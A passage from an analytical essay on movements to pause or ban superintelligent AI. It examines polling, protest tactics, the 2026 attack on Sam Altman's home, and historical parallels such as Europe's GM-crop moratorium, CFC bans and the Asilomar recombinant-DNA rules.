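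For the United States, 3.5 per cent is about 12 million people, and for Britain about 2.4 million. There are good reasons to doubt that such a crowd would have the same effect on AI policy. A dictator falls when soldiers, police and civil servants stop obeying, and a very large crowd includes many of their friends and relatives. AI companies depend on a few thousand specialists, on investors and on chips, and they could keep working through a demonstration of any size. An elected government can also stay in office while it waits for a crowd to go home. Even if 12 million Americans persuaded the US government, they would have no such influence over the Chinese government.

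Protest by less than 3.5 per cent of the population may be enough to change a policy. The campaign against landmines won a treaty without any mass demonstrations. An organiser who treats 3.5 per cent as a target could therefore waste years on unnecessary recruitment, or wrongly expect that reaching the target guarantees victory.

### Harrison's estimates for technology decisions

*Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) examines cases in which governments or researchers held back a technology, and estimates how much protest, including open letters and other public advocacy, raised the probability of each decision. For Europe's halt to new genetically modified crops, the estimate is 30 to 50 percentage points. If the halt had a 20 per cent chance without protest, that implies a 50 to 70 per cent chance with it.

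| Decision | Increase due to protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Britain's 2019 climate policies (specific emissions cuts) | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard experiment on reflecting sunlight | 30–60 |
| Europe's de facto moratorium on genetically modified crops | 30–50 |
| Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, a British experiment on reflecting sunlight | 10–30 |
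| Germany's phase-out of nuclear power | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer | 5–25 |
| Nuclear arms treaties after Reagan's shift | 5–15 |
| Kazakhstan giving up nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden giving up its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |

Harrison calls these ranges confidence intervals, but he set them by personal judgement, without a formula. He spent two to four hours reading about each case, then weighed the timing against rival explanations. Harvard's advisory committee put SCoPEx on hold about a month after Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people, published a letter against it. Harrison therefore gives protest much of the credit. He gives SPICE a lower range because its lead scientist blamed the cancellation on a conflict of interest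 over a patent.

Harrison acknowledges the weaknesses of this method and discloses having taken part in AI protests. The choice of cases is a more serious problem than any bias from that involvement, because every case on the list ended in some kind of restraint.

The order of the estimates is more believable than the numbers. Protest gets more credit for Reagan's change of position than for the treaties that followed, and more for national bans on CFCs than for the international rules. We would expect this pattern if each further step needs the agreement of people the protesters cannot reach. SCoPEx was also an easy target because it was a university experiment and Harvard had little money at stake in it. A treaty on superintelligence is more like the cases at the bottom of the table.

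### Slowing AI or stopping it

If protest works best when the public agrees, American opinion in the autumn of 2026 looked promising. But majorities often fail to get what they want. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy changes proposed between 1981 and 2002. Even when about 80 per cent of the public favoured a change, the government adopted it only about 43 per cent of the time.

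One reason is that people may agree on a direction without agreeing on a policy. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. In the survey, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. Democrats were more worried than Republicans, by 76 per cent to 54. But the question was about pace, and people who answered "too fast" may only want development to slow down.

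When polls let people choose between slowing AI development and stopping it, more people choose slowing. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, although most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which offered four options, 30 per cent wanted companies to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", while 47 per cent preferred to slow down. Campaigners and industry lobbyists can both cite this poll accurately, since 77 per cent wanted companies to slow or stop but 70 per cent did not choose stopping.

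The Sanders-Casar bill polled better. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the proposal to pause advanced AI development temporarily and prohibit superintelligence permanently. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports that 68 per cent supported it, including 63 per cent of Republicans, and 25 per cent opposed it. The firm released the results on 9 September, a day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so publicity about his resignation probably does not explain them.

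This does not establish 68 per cent support for a ban. The question combined a temporary measure with a permanent one, so people who liked only the pause could have answered yes. The sponsors had not yet released the bill's text, and support could shrink once opponents attacked the bill, as it did for Proposition 37.

Still, the bill may be more popular than a general halt because it seems to require less of ordinary users. A person can want medical AI to keep improving and still oppose building a superintelligence. In a survey of 1,000 registered voters by the communications firm Bryson Gillette, 58 per cent opposed companies building superintelligent AI, which the firm defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything. Mousicos (2026) adds in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that 61 per cent thought humans would keep little or no control over it. So support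 for banning only superintelligence could exceed the 30 per cent who chose "stop" in the Quinnipiac poll.

People also support policies that do not fit together well. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove it safe. At least a third of adults must have supported both. A legislator could please most of the same people by passing regulation without a pause.

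Polls sponsored by groups that want regulation also find support for it. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, reports that voters chose mandatory safety standards over every alternative they were offered. Quinnipiac, which has no such stake, found 86 per cent in favour of independent safety standards even if they slow AI development. Standards are therefore the obvious partial concession for a government under pressure to stop AI.

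### How voters rank AI

Salience, the importance people give an issue compared with others, is separate from which side they take. The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026 and reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) that 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction and still ranked other issues higher. About 2 per cent both expected extinction and put AI in their top two, so most of the voters who prioritised AI probably had other worries, such as jobs.

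Poll results on AI regulation depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77 per cent of registered voters in a Fox News poll called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. That poll was published the day before The Argument's survey began. Asking voters to name their top two issues is a better guide to how they will vote, because it makes them choose between issues they might all call urgent.

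Other polls also put AI well down the list. In July, Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) found that 84 per cent of likely voters named threats to democracy, the economy, immigration or healthcare as their top issue, leaving 16 per cent for everything else. AI probably moved up the list after September's warnings, but the November exit poll again asked voters for a rating, so it cannot show how AI ranked against other issues.

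Politicians respond more to public opinion when an issue matters more to voters, as the debate over data centres shows. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) cites a Fox News poll in which about 70 per cent of voters opposed building a data centre in their own community, nearly the same majority as supported the Sanders-Casar bill. Candidates of both parties in the midterms took up the idea of a data centre pause, and Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, backed a one-year moratorium. Democrats likely to run for president in 2028 meanwhile avoided Sanders's call to pause AI. People who live beside a building site have a personal reason to vote on it and can see who approved it, but a pause on AI development has no equivalent group of local residents behind it.

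Politicians also had little to lose. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67 per cent disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. A voter who trusts neither party on an issue has no reason to switch parties over it. Reagan similarly had little to lose in 1984, when some freeze supporters voted for him.

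A serious AI accident might quickly change how people who already dislike the technology vote. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, points to the Supreme Court's decision to end the national right to abortion. Polls had always shown that the decision would be unpopular, but they didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until it happened. A campaign that relies on such an accident needs it to be frightening enough to change votes and small enough to leave time to act.

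### Disruption and radical flanks

Many people agree with the campaign but few act on it, so some activists have turned to disruption to push the issue up the agenda. Disruption attracts attention, but it often reduces support for the group that uses it. In a series of experiments, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (*The Activist's Dilemma*, 2020) had people read about or watch protests. Participants became less supportive when protesters blocked roads or damaged property, mainly because they identified less with the protesters.

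Radical tactics by one group may increase support for a more moderate group in the same movement. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, describing animal rights and climate movements that had a moderate faction and, in some versions, a radical one. Participants supported the moderates more when the other faction used radical tactics, because the moderates looked reasonable by comparison. Radical demands alone did not have this effect. Haines had found something similar in donations to civil rights groups.

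Some evidence from outside the laboratory comes from November 2022, when the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway for several days. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues surveyed the same people before and after the disruption. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more conventional environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent, and rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The study had no comparison group that the blockade had not reached, so other news that week could have contributed to the rise.

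These studies measure sympathy for organisations, and passing a law takes much more than sympathy. Their findings also depend on people being able to tell the groups apart. PauseAI could benefit from Stop AI's blockades if the public sees two groups with different methods, but a voter who has heard of neither may remember only that opponents of AI blocked a door.

Violent protest is riskier than nonviolent protest. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow studied black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Counties near nonviolent protests moved 1.6 to 2.5 per cent towards the Democrats in presidential elections. Wasow then used rainfall in April 1968, after the murder of Martin Luther King, to estimate the effect of violent protests, and found that they moved white voters 1.5 to 7.9 per cent towards the Republicans. The size of that effect is very uncertain, but its direction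 is bad for the protesters' cause.

Some evidence suggests that violence can help a cause. Enos, Kaufman and Sands (2019) found that support for spending on public schools rose in Los Angeles after the 1992 riot, and in Gamson's study, groups that used violence succeeded more often. But the rioters in Los Angeles belonged to a community with grievances that many other residents recognised. Someone who attacks an AI executive does not represent a comparable community, and the attack gives the movement's opponents an easy way to avoid discussing the technology.

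### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, someone tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) identifies the suspect as Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, who also allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down.

Reporters soon found that Moreno-Gama had used the online forums of both protest groups. PauseAI said the suspect had joined its public Discord server two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. In one, from December 2025, the suspect warned that "we are close to midnight" and that it was time to act. On Stop AI's forum, the suspect had asked whether talking about violence would lead to a ban, and stopped posting after being told yes. Both groups condemned the attack and said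 Moreno-Gama had never been a member.

Stop AI was already in a weak position. The previous November, OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers told police that Sam Kirchner, a Stop AI co-founder, was threatening to kill people at the company's offices. Kirchner had allegedly assaulted another of the group's leaders in a dispute, during which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence, and had then disappeared. Stop AI says it removed him in 2025. After the attack on Altman's home, Valerie Sizemore, one of the group's five leaders, told Goldman that some members were anxious about being linked to it. Sizemore thought nonviolent organising had become more important because it gave people an alternative to violence.

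A firebombing harmed PauseAI's American group mostly by taking up its time and damaging its reputation. Holly Elmore was travelling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, and spent part of the trip answering questions about the attack. She had expelled Stop AI's founders from PauseAI over their willingness to break the law. She said the American group vets its volunteers, but vetting does little about a public chat server that anyone can join.

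Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the critic who traced the movement's donors, told Goldman that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody mentions violence. This risk is plausible, and the movement would find it hard to remove because the danger of extinction is its main argument for a ban. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, replied that it would be wrong to blame violence on the existence of groups that campaign for regulation or a pause, and that ignoring their concerns could make extremism worse. A single attack cannot settle this disagreement, because nobody knows what Moreno-Gama would have done without the forums.

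If the attack put off potential supporters, it did not stop tens of thousands of people from signing up with PauseAI five months later. Its effect on legislators is harder to judge, because a politician who quietly decides not to meet a protest group leaves no record of the decision.

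## Coalitions, company pressure and genetically modified crops

Campaigns form coalitions partly because a politician who avoids a protest group may still have to meet a trade union, a farmers' association or the local bishop. A coalition is an alliance of organisations that keep their own members and purposes but work together for a shared demand. The European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops had an unusually broad coalition, and it won over supermarkets before it won over most governments.

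### What a coalition adds and what it costs

A partner organisation brings voters the campaign could not recruit by itself, and they hear about the issue from people they already trust. It also makes the demand look more legitimate. An official can dismiss environmentalists who object to a new crop as hostile to technology, but this is harder when farmers object too. Established partners often have political access too, for example through a lobbyist who already knows a committee's staff.

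In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described an especially effective kind of alliance. Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays, without needing to like each other or even meet. The Baptists disapproved of drinking, which gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, and the bootleggers stood to make money while their legal competitors were closed.

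A coalition can demand only what all its members will accept. Each new partner adds supporters but may insist on removing something from the demand. If the partners cannot agree, they may settle for a vague slogan or a long list of demands. A coalition is therefore strongest when a single measure would solve every partner's problem.

### How Europe stopped approving GM crops

The activist network predated the public controversy. Stecklow (1999), reporting for The Wall Street Journal, traces it partly to a 1986 meeting in Washington between Jeremy Rifkin, an American critic of biotechnology, and Benedikt Haerlin, a German Green politician who later led Greenpeace's campaign against GM food. They made little progress for ten years. As late as 1995, some Greenpeace organisers doubted that the issue was worth fighting because several products were already on their way to market.

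In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease", after years of official assurances that beef was safe. Many Europeans stopped believing what officials told them about food. GM crops had nothing to do with BSE, but in April the European Union approved imports of a soybean modified to survive Monsanto's weedkiller, which Monsanto itself had developed. The first American harvest arrived that autumn with GM and ordinary beans mixed. Manufacturers put soya in thousands of processed foods, so shoppers could not easily avoid GM soya.

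The groups that objected to GM crops had different reasons. Environmentalists feared the crops would breed with wild plants, and consumer groups wanted labels and more safety tests. Britain's organic farmers worried about contamination of their fields, while the French farmers' union Confédération Paysanne disliked depending on a few seed companies. Some religious people thought scientists were interfering with creation. Prince Charles, an organic farmer, wrote in June 1998 that genetic engineering entered "realms that belong to God and God alone". Keeping GM crops out of Europe would address all these complaints, so the groups did not have to agree on anything else. They also managed with little money. Greenpeace International budgeted only $250,000 for the campaign in 1999.

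Individual governments acted first. *Synchronised national publics as functional equivalent of an integrated European public* (Seifert, 2006) describes how Austria and Luxembourg banned a GM maize in early 1997, shortly after the EU had approved it. France changed its policy on the same maize several times. In Britain the uproar peaked in February 1999, when an international group of scientists publicly supported Arpad Pusztai, who had lost his job after saying on television that GM food might damage health. The Royal Society later judged his experiments flawed, but by then GM food had led the national news for more than a week.

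Public opinion turned against GM food quickly. *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich, 2018) reports that between 1996 and 1999 opposition rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France and from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece.

Activists also learned to use the approval procedure. Any member state could object to an application or ask for more data before it decided. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth sent scientific papers to sympathetic officials in countries such as Austria and Denmark, and put them in touch with scientists critical of GM crops. Companies' applications were often sketchy, so gaps were easy to find. The requests piled up, and the EU approved no GM crops after April 1998. Other activists tore up test fields. Harrison found that European field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002.

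When the EU's environment ministers met in June 1999 to revise the rules on GM products, they refused to declare a moratorium, according to BioCentury's *Timeline lengthens for GM approvals* (1999), but the result was much the same. Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would have new authorisations suspended until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products (Europaudvalget's *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999)). Seven more governments signed a softer declaration, promising not to authorise any GM product until it was shown to be harmless. Of the fifteen members, only Britain, Ireland and Portugal signed neither.

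The five governments held 30 of the 87 votes in the Council of Ministers, and 26 were enough to block a decision. A European Commission spokesman told The Independent that there "isn't and won't be a sufficient majority for new products". But if the ministers failed to decide, the rules let the Commission approve a crop by itself. CORDIS's *Commissioner calls for explanation of GMO hypocrisy* (1999) reports that the Commission did not think a general suspension was the way forward. Even so, the Commission held back for almost five years. The moratorium lasted because the Commission was unwilling to overrule governments whose voters were angry.

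By 2004 the EU had the labelling and traceability rules that the five governments had demanded. The United States, Canada and Argentina had also challenged the moratorium at the World Trade Organization. On 19 May 2004, after ministers had again failed to agree, the Commission authorised a GM sweetcorn from the Swiss company Syngenta for eating but not for growing (Agence Europe, *Commission authorises import and sales of Bt 11 genetically modified sweetcorn*, 2004). It required the label "genetically modified sweet maize" (European Commission, 2004).

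The end of the moratorium changed little in the shops, because few supermarkets wanted to sell food labelled as genetically modified. European farmers still grow almost no GM crops apart from one type of maize, which is grown mostly in Spain.

### Supermarkets as a chokepoint

British activists effectively closed their country's market for GM food, while a similar American movement had a negligible impact. In *Targeting capital*, Schurman and Munro (2009) attribute much of this difference to the food industry's structure and culture. In a later book, which Mohorčich quotes, they describe European supermarkets as "both very powerful and very vulnerable". Two decades of mergers had left a few chains buying much of Europe's food, so suppliers had to do what they asked. The chains also competed fiercely on their reputation for quality, and a food scare could send customers to a rival.

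Levidow and Bijman (2002) point out in *Farm Inputs under Pressure from the European Food Industry* that own-brand products made the supermarkets even more vulnerable. A supermarket has to defend anything sold under its own name, whereas it can leave manufacturers to defend their own brands.

Iceland, a British frozen-food retailer, was the first chain to act, announcing in March 1998 that it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand food. Its founder later called this "very much my personal decision" (GMWatch's *GM food was "foisted on consumers"*). Most other large European chains followed within about a year. Several, including Sainsbury's, Carrefour and Migros, formed a consortium to buy non-GM soya and maize. Supermarkets put pressure on manufacturers, manufacturers on grain traders, and traders on farmers as far away as the United States and Brazil. American soya exports to Europe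 fell from $2.1 billion in 1996 to $1.1 billion in 1999, according to The Nation's *The Politics of Food*, although lower world prices probably explain part of the drop.

The supermarkets were responding to fairly few complaints. Marks & Spencer told a House of Lords inquiry that customers had demanded the change, but when the Lords asked how many, it said a rather small percentage (The Conversation's *Whatever happened to bans on GM produce in British supermarkets*). Almost nobody was asking for GM food and ordinary soya cost little more, so giving up GM ingredients was an inexpensive way to avoid a scandal.

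The best evidence for the chokepoint theory comes from countries where most people didn't oppose GM food. In 1999 only 25 per cent of Dutch people and 30 per cent of Spaniards opposed it. Levidow and Bijman report that most Dutch suppliers nevertheless changed their recipes after the two largest chains asked them to label GM ingredients. Spanish retailers had excluded such ingredients by early 2000, partly because French companies owned or part-owned three of the biggest chains, so a campaign in France could change what people ate in Spain.

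The pressure was weakest on animal feed. Shoppers do not see what a chicken has eaten, and farms use so much soya and maize that keeping GM grain separate is expensive. Some British and French companies did keep it separate, but Europe has continued to import large amounts of GM soya for feed.

### Why the American campaign won less

American activists faced a different regulator and supply chain. The United States generally judges a food by the safety of the finished product, while EU law treats genetic engineering itself as a reason for extra scrutiny. The United States also had no equivalent of Austria or Denmark, whose governments could hold up a national approval. American grain handlers and processors were more concentrated than retailers and had less to fear from shoppers. They turned most GM maize and soya into oil, syrup and animal feed. By 2006 almost 90 per cent of the American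 soya crop was GM.

The American coalition also had weaknesses. The Nation's *Food Fight Comes to America* reports that Carol Tucker Foreman, a well-connected lobbyist, coordinated an alliance of consumer groups called the Safe Food Coalition while Monsanto was paying her to lobby for its growth hormone for dairy cows. Lobbyists' connections can help a coalition, but their other clients may create conflicts of interest.

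Mohorčich also lists some American victories. Farmers stopped growing a GM potato after restaurant chains and catering companies said they feared campaigns about their french fries. Monsanto shelved a GM wheat, and the food companies Frito-Lay, Gerber and Heinz gave up GM ingredients in 1999. Comparing Europe with America cannot separate the effect of supermarkets from the effects of BSE, the press or the law. The American cases help because the potato and the soybean had the same regulator and the same public, but potatoes depended on a few buyers with famous brands. Activists who later tried to reach shoppers through labelling laws did worse, as in California in 2012.

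### CFCs and the companies that changed sides

Companies may support a ban if they can sell the replacement. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer. According to *What does it take to ban a thing?*, a forum post summarising other people's accounts of several bans, eighteen companies made most of the world's CFCs in the early 1980s. DuPont made about a quarter, but CFCs were only 3 per cent of its sales. American producers opposed a ban until 1986, when DuPont expected to have alternatives. European governments held out until their own producers, such as Britain's ICI, caught up on alternatives.

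DuPont's substitutes were not ready in 1986, but the company said it could have them in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The threat of a ban helped bring about the substitutes, and having them made the ban acceptable.

A commenter on the post objected, mostly correctly, that AI has no comparable substitute. Companies that sell specialised AI, such as drug-design tools, might gain customers and investment if a ban stopped work on superintelligence. But the leading AI companies have staked far more than 3 per cent of their business on increasingly capable general systems, and they would probably need a very profitable alternative before they supported a ban.

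### Harrison's comparison with AI

In 2023 Harrison studied the crop campaign to judge whether protest could soon bring about a pause in AI development led by the United States. He spent 70 to 80 hours reading about GM crops and surveyed six historians. He chose the case because GM crops, like AI at the time, were profitable, had powerful backers and had not caused an obvious disaster. He was encouraged by public worry about AI and by how few people had taken part in most of the crop protests. But he concluded that a pause would be difficult, mainly because AI protesters had no allies in power, whereas several European governments in the late 1990s included Green parties.

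Several of Harrison's premises no longer hold. He thought AI companies were probably lobbying no harder than biotechnology companies had. Biotechnology companies spent more than $140 million on US lobbying between 1998 and 2003, and Leading the Future alone started with a comparable sum. Harrison also doubted that any policymaker supported a pause. The Sanders-Casar bill shows that some now do, although its sponsors do not help run a government, as some of the Greens did.

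Harrison was also waiting for a trigger event, and suggested that AI safety researchers might go on strike. Jacob Coxon's resignation was close to what Harrison suggested, and it came shortly before PauseAI's surge of sign-ups.

Harrison expected company campaigns to fail because AI developers were not working for short-term profit. OpenAI had lost $540 million in 2022 and was giving much of its product away. The leading companies now depend more on business customers, and Anthropic has public shareholders, so they are more exposed to commercial pressure. Finally, he assumed that American control over chips would make a unilateral pause possible. Scher and colleagues' estimate of how soon a Chinese company might catch up makes such a pause look much shorter.

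His point about decentralisation has held up better. An Austrian ban mattered because Austria also had a say in EU approvals, but if California banned training advanced models, companies could train them in Texas.

### What the AI movement's partners want

Harrison recommended an alliance with artists and was sceptical about most other groups, but the coalition has since grown well beyond artists. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement published in March about keeping humans in charge of AI, lists about forty organisations. They include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the labour federation AFL-CIO. The list also includes the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, Progressive Democrats of America, PauseAI and ControlAI. The range is impressive, but an organisation can sign a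 declaration and still spend its whole lobbying budget on other issues.

The partners in the October walkout were much less varied. Irreplaceable lists eighteen, including National Nurses United, the Sunrise Movement, Women's March and Food & Water Watch. Most are progressive, and none is a prominent conservative or religious organisation. Only three groups, Public Citizen, UltraViolet and Evitable, appear on both lists. So conservatives were willing to sign a general statement, but they were largely absent when the coalition tried to bring people out to protest.

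Unions mostly want a say in how employers use AI. SAG-AFTRA seeks consent and payment for digital copies of performers, and has signed agreements that allow such copies. The American Federation of Teachers announced a training academy in 2025 with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, so it does not want to stop AI altogether. Both unions could probably accept a ban on superintelligence, which would not hurt their members now and might save their jobs later. Organised labour would find it harder to accept a freeze on all AI development, because construction unions want the work of building data centres.

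Religious and family groups tend to worry about children becoming attached to chatbots and about machines taking over human roles. They have little reason to oppose a ban on superintelligence, and some may welcome it on moral grounds. But their most urgent concern is products that children already use, which the ban would leave on sale.

Environmental groups are the least natural fit for a coalition against superintelligence. Food & Water Watch has called for a national moratorium on new data centres. A ban on superintelligence would do little for the group's members if companies could keep building data centres to run permitted models.

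The Pro-Human AI Coalition, a separate alliance of more than fifty organisations, shows how a demand can fade as respectable partners join. Anthony Aguirre, who proposed hard caps on computing power, co-founded it, and its members include the Atlantic Council and Aspen Digital. Its five areas of work include coordinating policy, cooperating with countries other than the United States and China, and designing safer AI systems, but none of the five is a ban. The alliance may still help Aguirre meet people who would never attend a PauseAI march.

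Most of these groups could therefore share the demand for a ban on superintelligence, since few would lose anything by it. But hardly any joined because of it, and they might support it without doing much work for it.

### Data centres and the November ballots

Opponents of data centres have been winning votes. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, by CNBC's count. The industry lost almost everywhere, according to *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). *Revolting Against Data Centers* (Capital B, 2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and lists utility bills, water use and air pollution among the opponents' reasons.

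These results are better evidence than a poll, because people voted after hearing both sides. But we can learn little from them about superintelligence. A resident who keeps a data centre out of town has got what they wanted and may have no further interest in AI. The company can build elsewhere, and a promise to pay for its own electricity might have satisfied many of the same voters.

### Joining extinction risk to other grievances

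Irreplaceable combines all these complaints in one slogan about refusing to give up "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives". One reason to combine them is that few voters both expect extinction and treat AI as a priority, as The Argument's survey showed, so a movement of only those voters would be very small. Layoffs and electricity bills are also easier to see than a future loss of control. Unions have members, staff and experience of strikes, all of which the AI groups lack. The same few companies are responsible for many of the problems people complain about, so organisers can name an opponent. Harrison had advised protesters to name one because people rarely march against an abstract risk.

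Some issues in a coalition are linked by more than tactics. AI that could do every job would threaten both employment and human control, so workers and people campaigning against extinction risk may want to stop the same system. This is less true of child safety, because a chatbot can harm a teenager without being especially capable.

The main argument against joining them is that nearly every other grievance has an easier remedy than a ban. Legislators can set age limits for chatbots, make companies pay for power lines, or tax AI profits and compensate workers. If they do, the partners who cared about those problems may leave, as many supporters of the test-ban movement did once they stopped worrying about strontium-90. A tax on AI could also make a halt harder, because governments would come to rely on the revenue.

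A broad list of complaints can also make the issue partisan. Republicans are already less likely than Democrats to think AI is developing too fast, and a coalition that looks like a wing of the Democratic Party could lose the Republicans who share that concern. Each added claim gives opponents something else to attack. If campaigners exaggerate how much water data centres use, critics can discredit them without discussing superintelligence.

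Some supporters are uneasy about using arguments they do not believe to recruit people. In the comments on the post about CFCs, one reader suggested helping people who want to ban advanced AI "for the wrong reasons", and asked whether religious leaders might object to scientists "playing God". A religious reader replied that this argument would not work, but that many believers would object to a machine without a soul. The exchange suggests that partners choose their own arguments better than outsiders do.

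Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes opponents of AI with very different motives. Laiba Rehman, a PauseAI volunteer, put her astrophysics degree on hold because she believes AI could cause human extinction within two years. The article also covers artists, housing campaigners and schoolchildren. Payment might satisfy an artist, but it would not address Rehman's concern.

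The crop campaign only partly supports the case for a broad coalition, because one measure addressed all its partners' complaints and no single AI law would. A looser alliance, in which groups back each other's bills but keep their demands separate, looks safer. Sanders has more or less done this by putting the data-centre moratorium and the superintelligence ban in separate bills. Congress could still pass only the easier bill, but it could not as easily present that bill as an answer to both demands.

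### Looking for AI's supermarkets

Supermarkets were a good target because they could change what the whole industry produced and they feared how their customers would react. It is hard to find a company in the AI supply chain with both traits.

Chip suppliers have power over AI developers. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train advanced AI, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print their finest features. But these companies sell mainly to other companies and, unlike supermarkets, have no own-brand food to protect. A consumer boycott would hardly hurt them, and they profit from every new data centre. Governments can restrict them through export controls, so their control over supply is useful mostly to a movement that has already persuaded a government. Harrison considered whether activists might physically block chip shipments,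 but rejected the idea because it would lose public support and invite a crackdown.

In disputes over data-centre sites, by contrast, local politicians fear residents, as the November votes showed, but no town controls enough of the world's computing power to stop a company. Many refusals together could still raise costs and slow construction, but they could also push projects to countries where residents have no vote on them.

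Business customers look more like supermarkets, because banks, hospitals and retailers put their own names on services that run on AI. But supermarkets could switch to non-GM soya that did the same job, whereas a bank that drops one leading AI company will probably turn to another that is also trying to build more capable systems. Large customers could copy the non-GM consortium by agreeing to buy only from developers that pledge not to build superintelligence. This would work only if some good supplier made the pledge and customers cared more about the pledge than about having the best model.

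Insurers could make AI expensive by refusing to cover it. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several, including AIG and WR Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. But these exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, and a rich developer can operate without full insurance. Governments can also step in when insurers refuse. Private insurers would not fully cover nuclear accidents in the 1950s, so Congress limited the industry's liability so that companies would build the plants.

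Investors reacted to the campaigns against biotechnology. In 1999 Deutsche Bank urged its clients to get out of agricultural biotechnology. *From Streets to Suites*, a study of German drug companies, found that protest made biotechnology look like a more uncertain investment, so some companies moved away from projects in Germany. The effect varied with how each company made decisions, and the companies that moved away from German projects did not necessarily give up the technology.

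AI investors could likewise move their money to a friendlier country, and companies such as Google can pay for much of their research from their profits. Investors would probably withdraw on a large scale only if they believed that several governments were about to impose a ban. Their withdrawal might then speed up a political victory, but only if campaigners were already close to winning one.

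## Scientists and company insiders as a source of restraint

The people who build AI systems can help a prohibition movement in ways that most supporters cannot. Their warnings are credible because they know the technology and often risk their careers by criticising it. They can tell legislators exactly which experiments or systems to forbid, and they can refuse to do the work or leave their companies.

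*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) treats AI researchers as an "epistemic community", a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about their subject and about what policy should achieve. Research on earlier examples, such as the nuclear scientists and strategists behind the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, suggests these groups are most persuasive when the issue is uncertain, policy is still at an early or technical stage, and the experts are more united than their opponents.

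But restraint by experts tends to end in self-regulation, in which a profession writes its own rules and largely enforces them itself. Most researchers want to continue their work, so they look for conditions that would let them. Officials who don't understand the work ask the researchers to draft the rules. The researchers can relax those rules if they later decide the danger was smaller than they feared, and by then some of them may own shares in companies that would benefit.

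### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues pointed out that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1973 other Californian researchers found a much easier way to splice together DNA from different organisms, and many laboratories wanted to make this recombinant DNA.

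In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* and *Nature*. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and splicing in DNA from animal viruses. As far as historians know, everyone complied. The signatories were leaders of the field who were halting their own work, and scientists lost little by waiting. Nobody had a product to sell yet, and a scientist who ignored the request would have risked grants and reputation to gain a lead of a few months.

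About 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, along with a few lawyers and journalists. The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda. The participants replaced the moratorium with graded safety rules, under which riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. A few experiments stayed off limits. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, made similar rules a condition of its grants, but private companies did not have to follow them.

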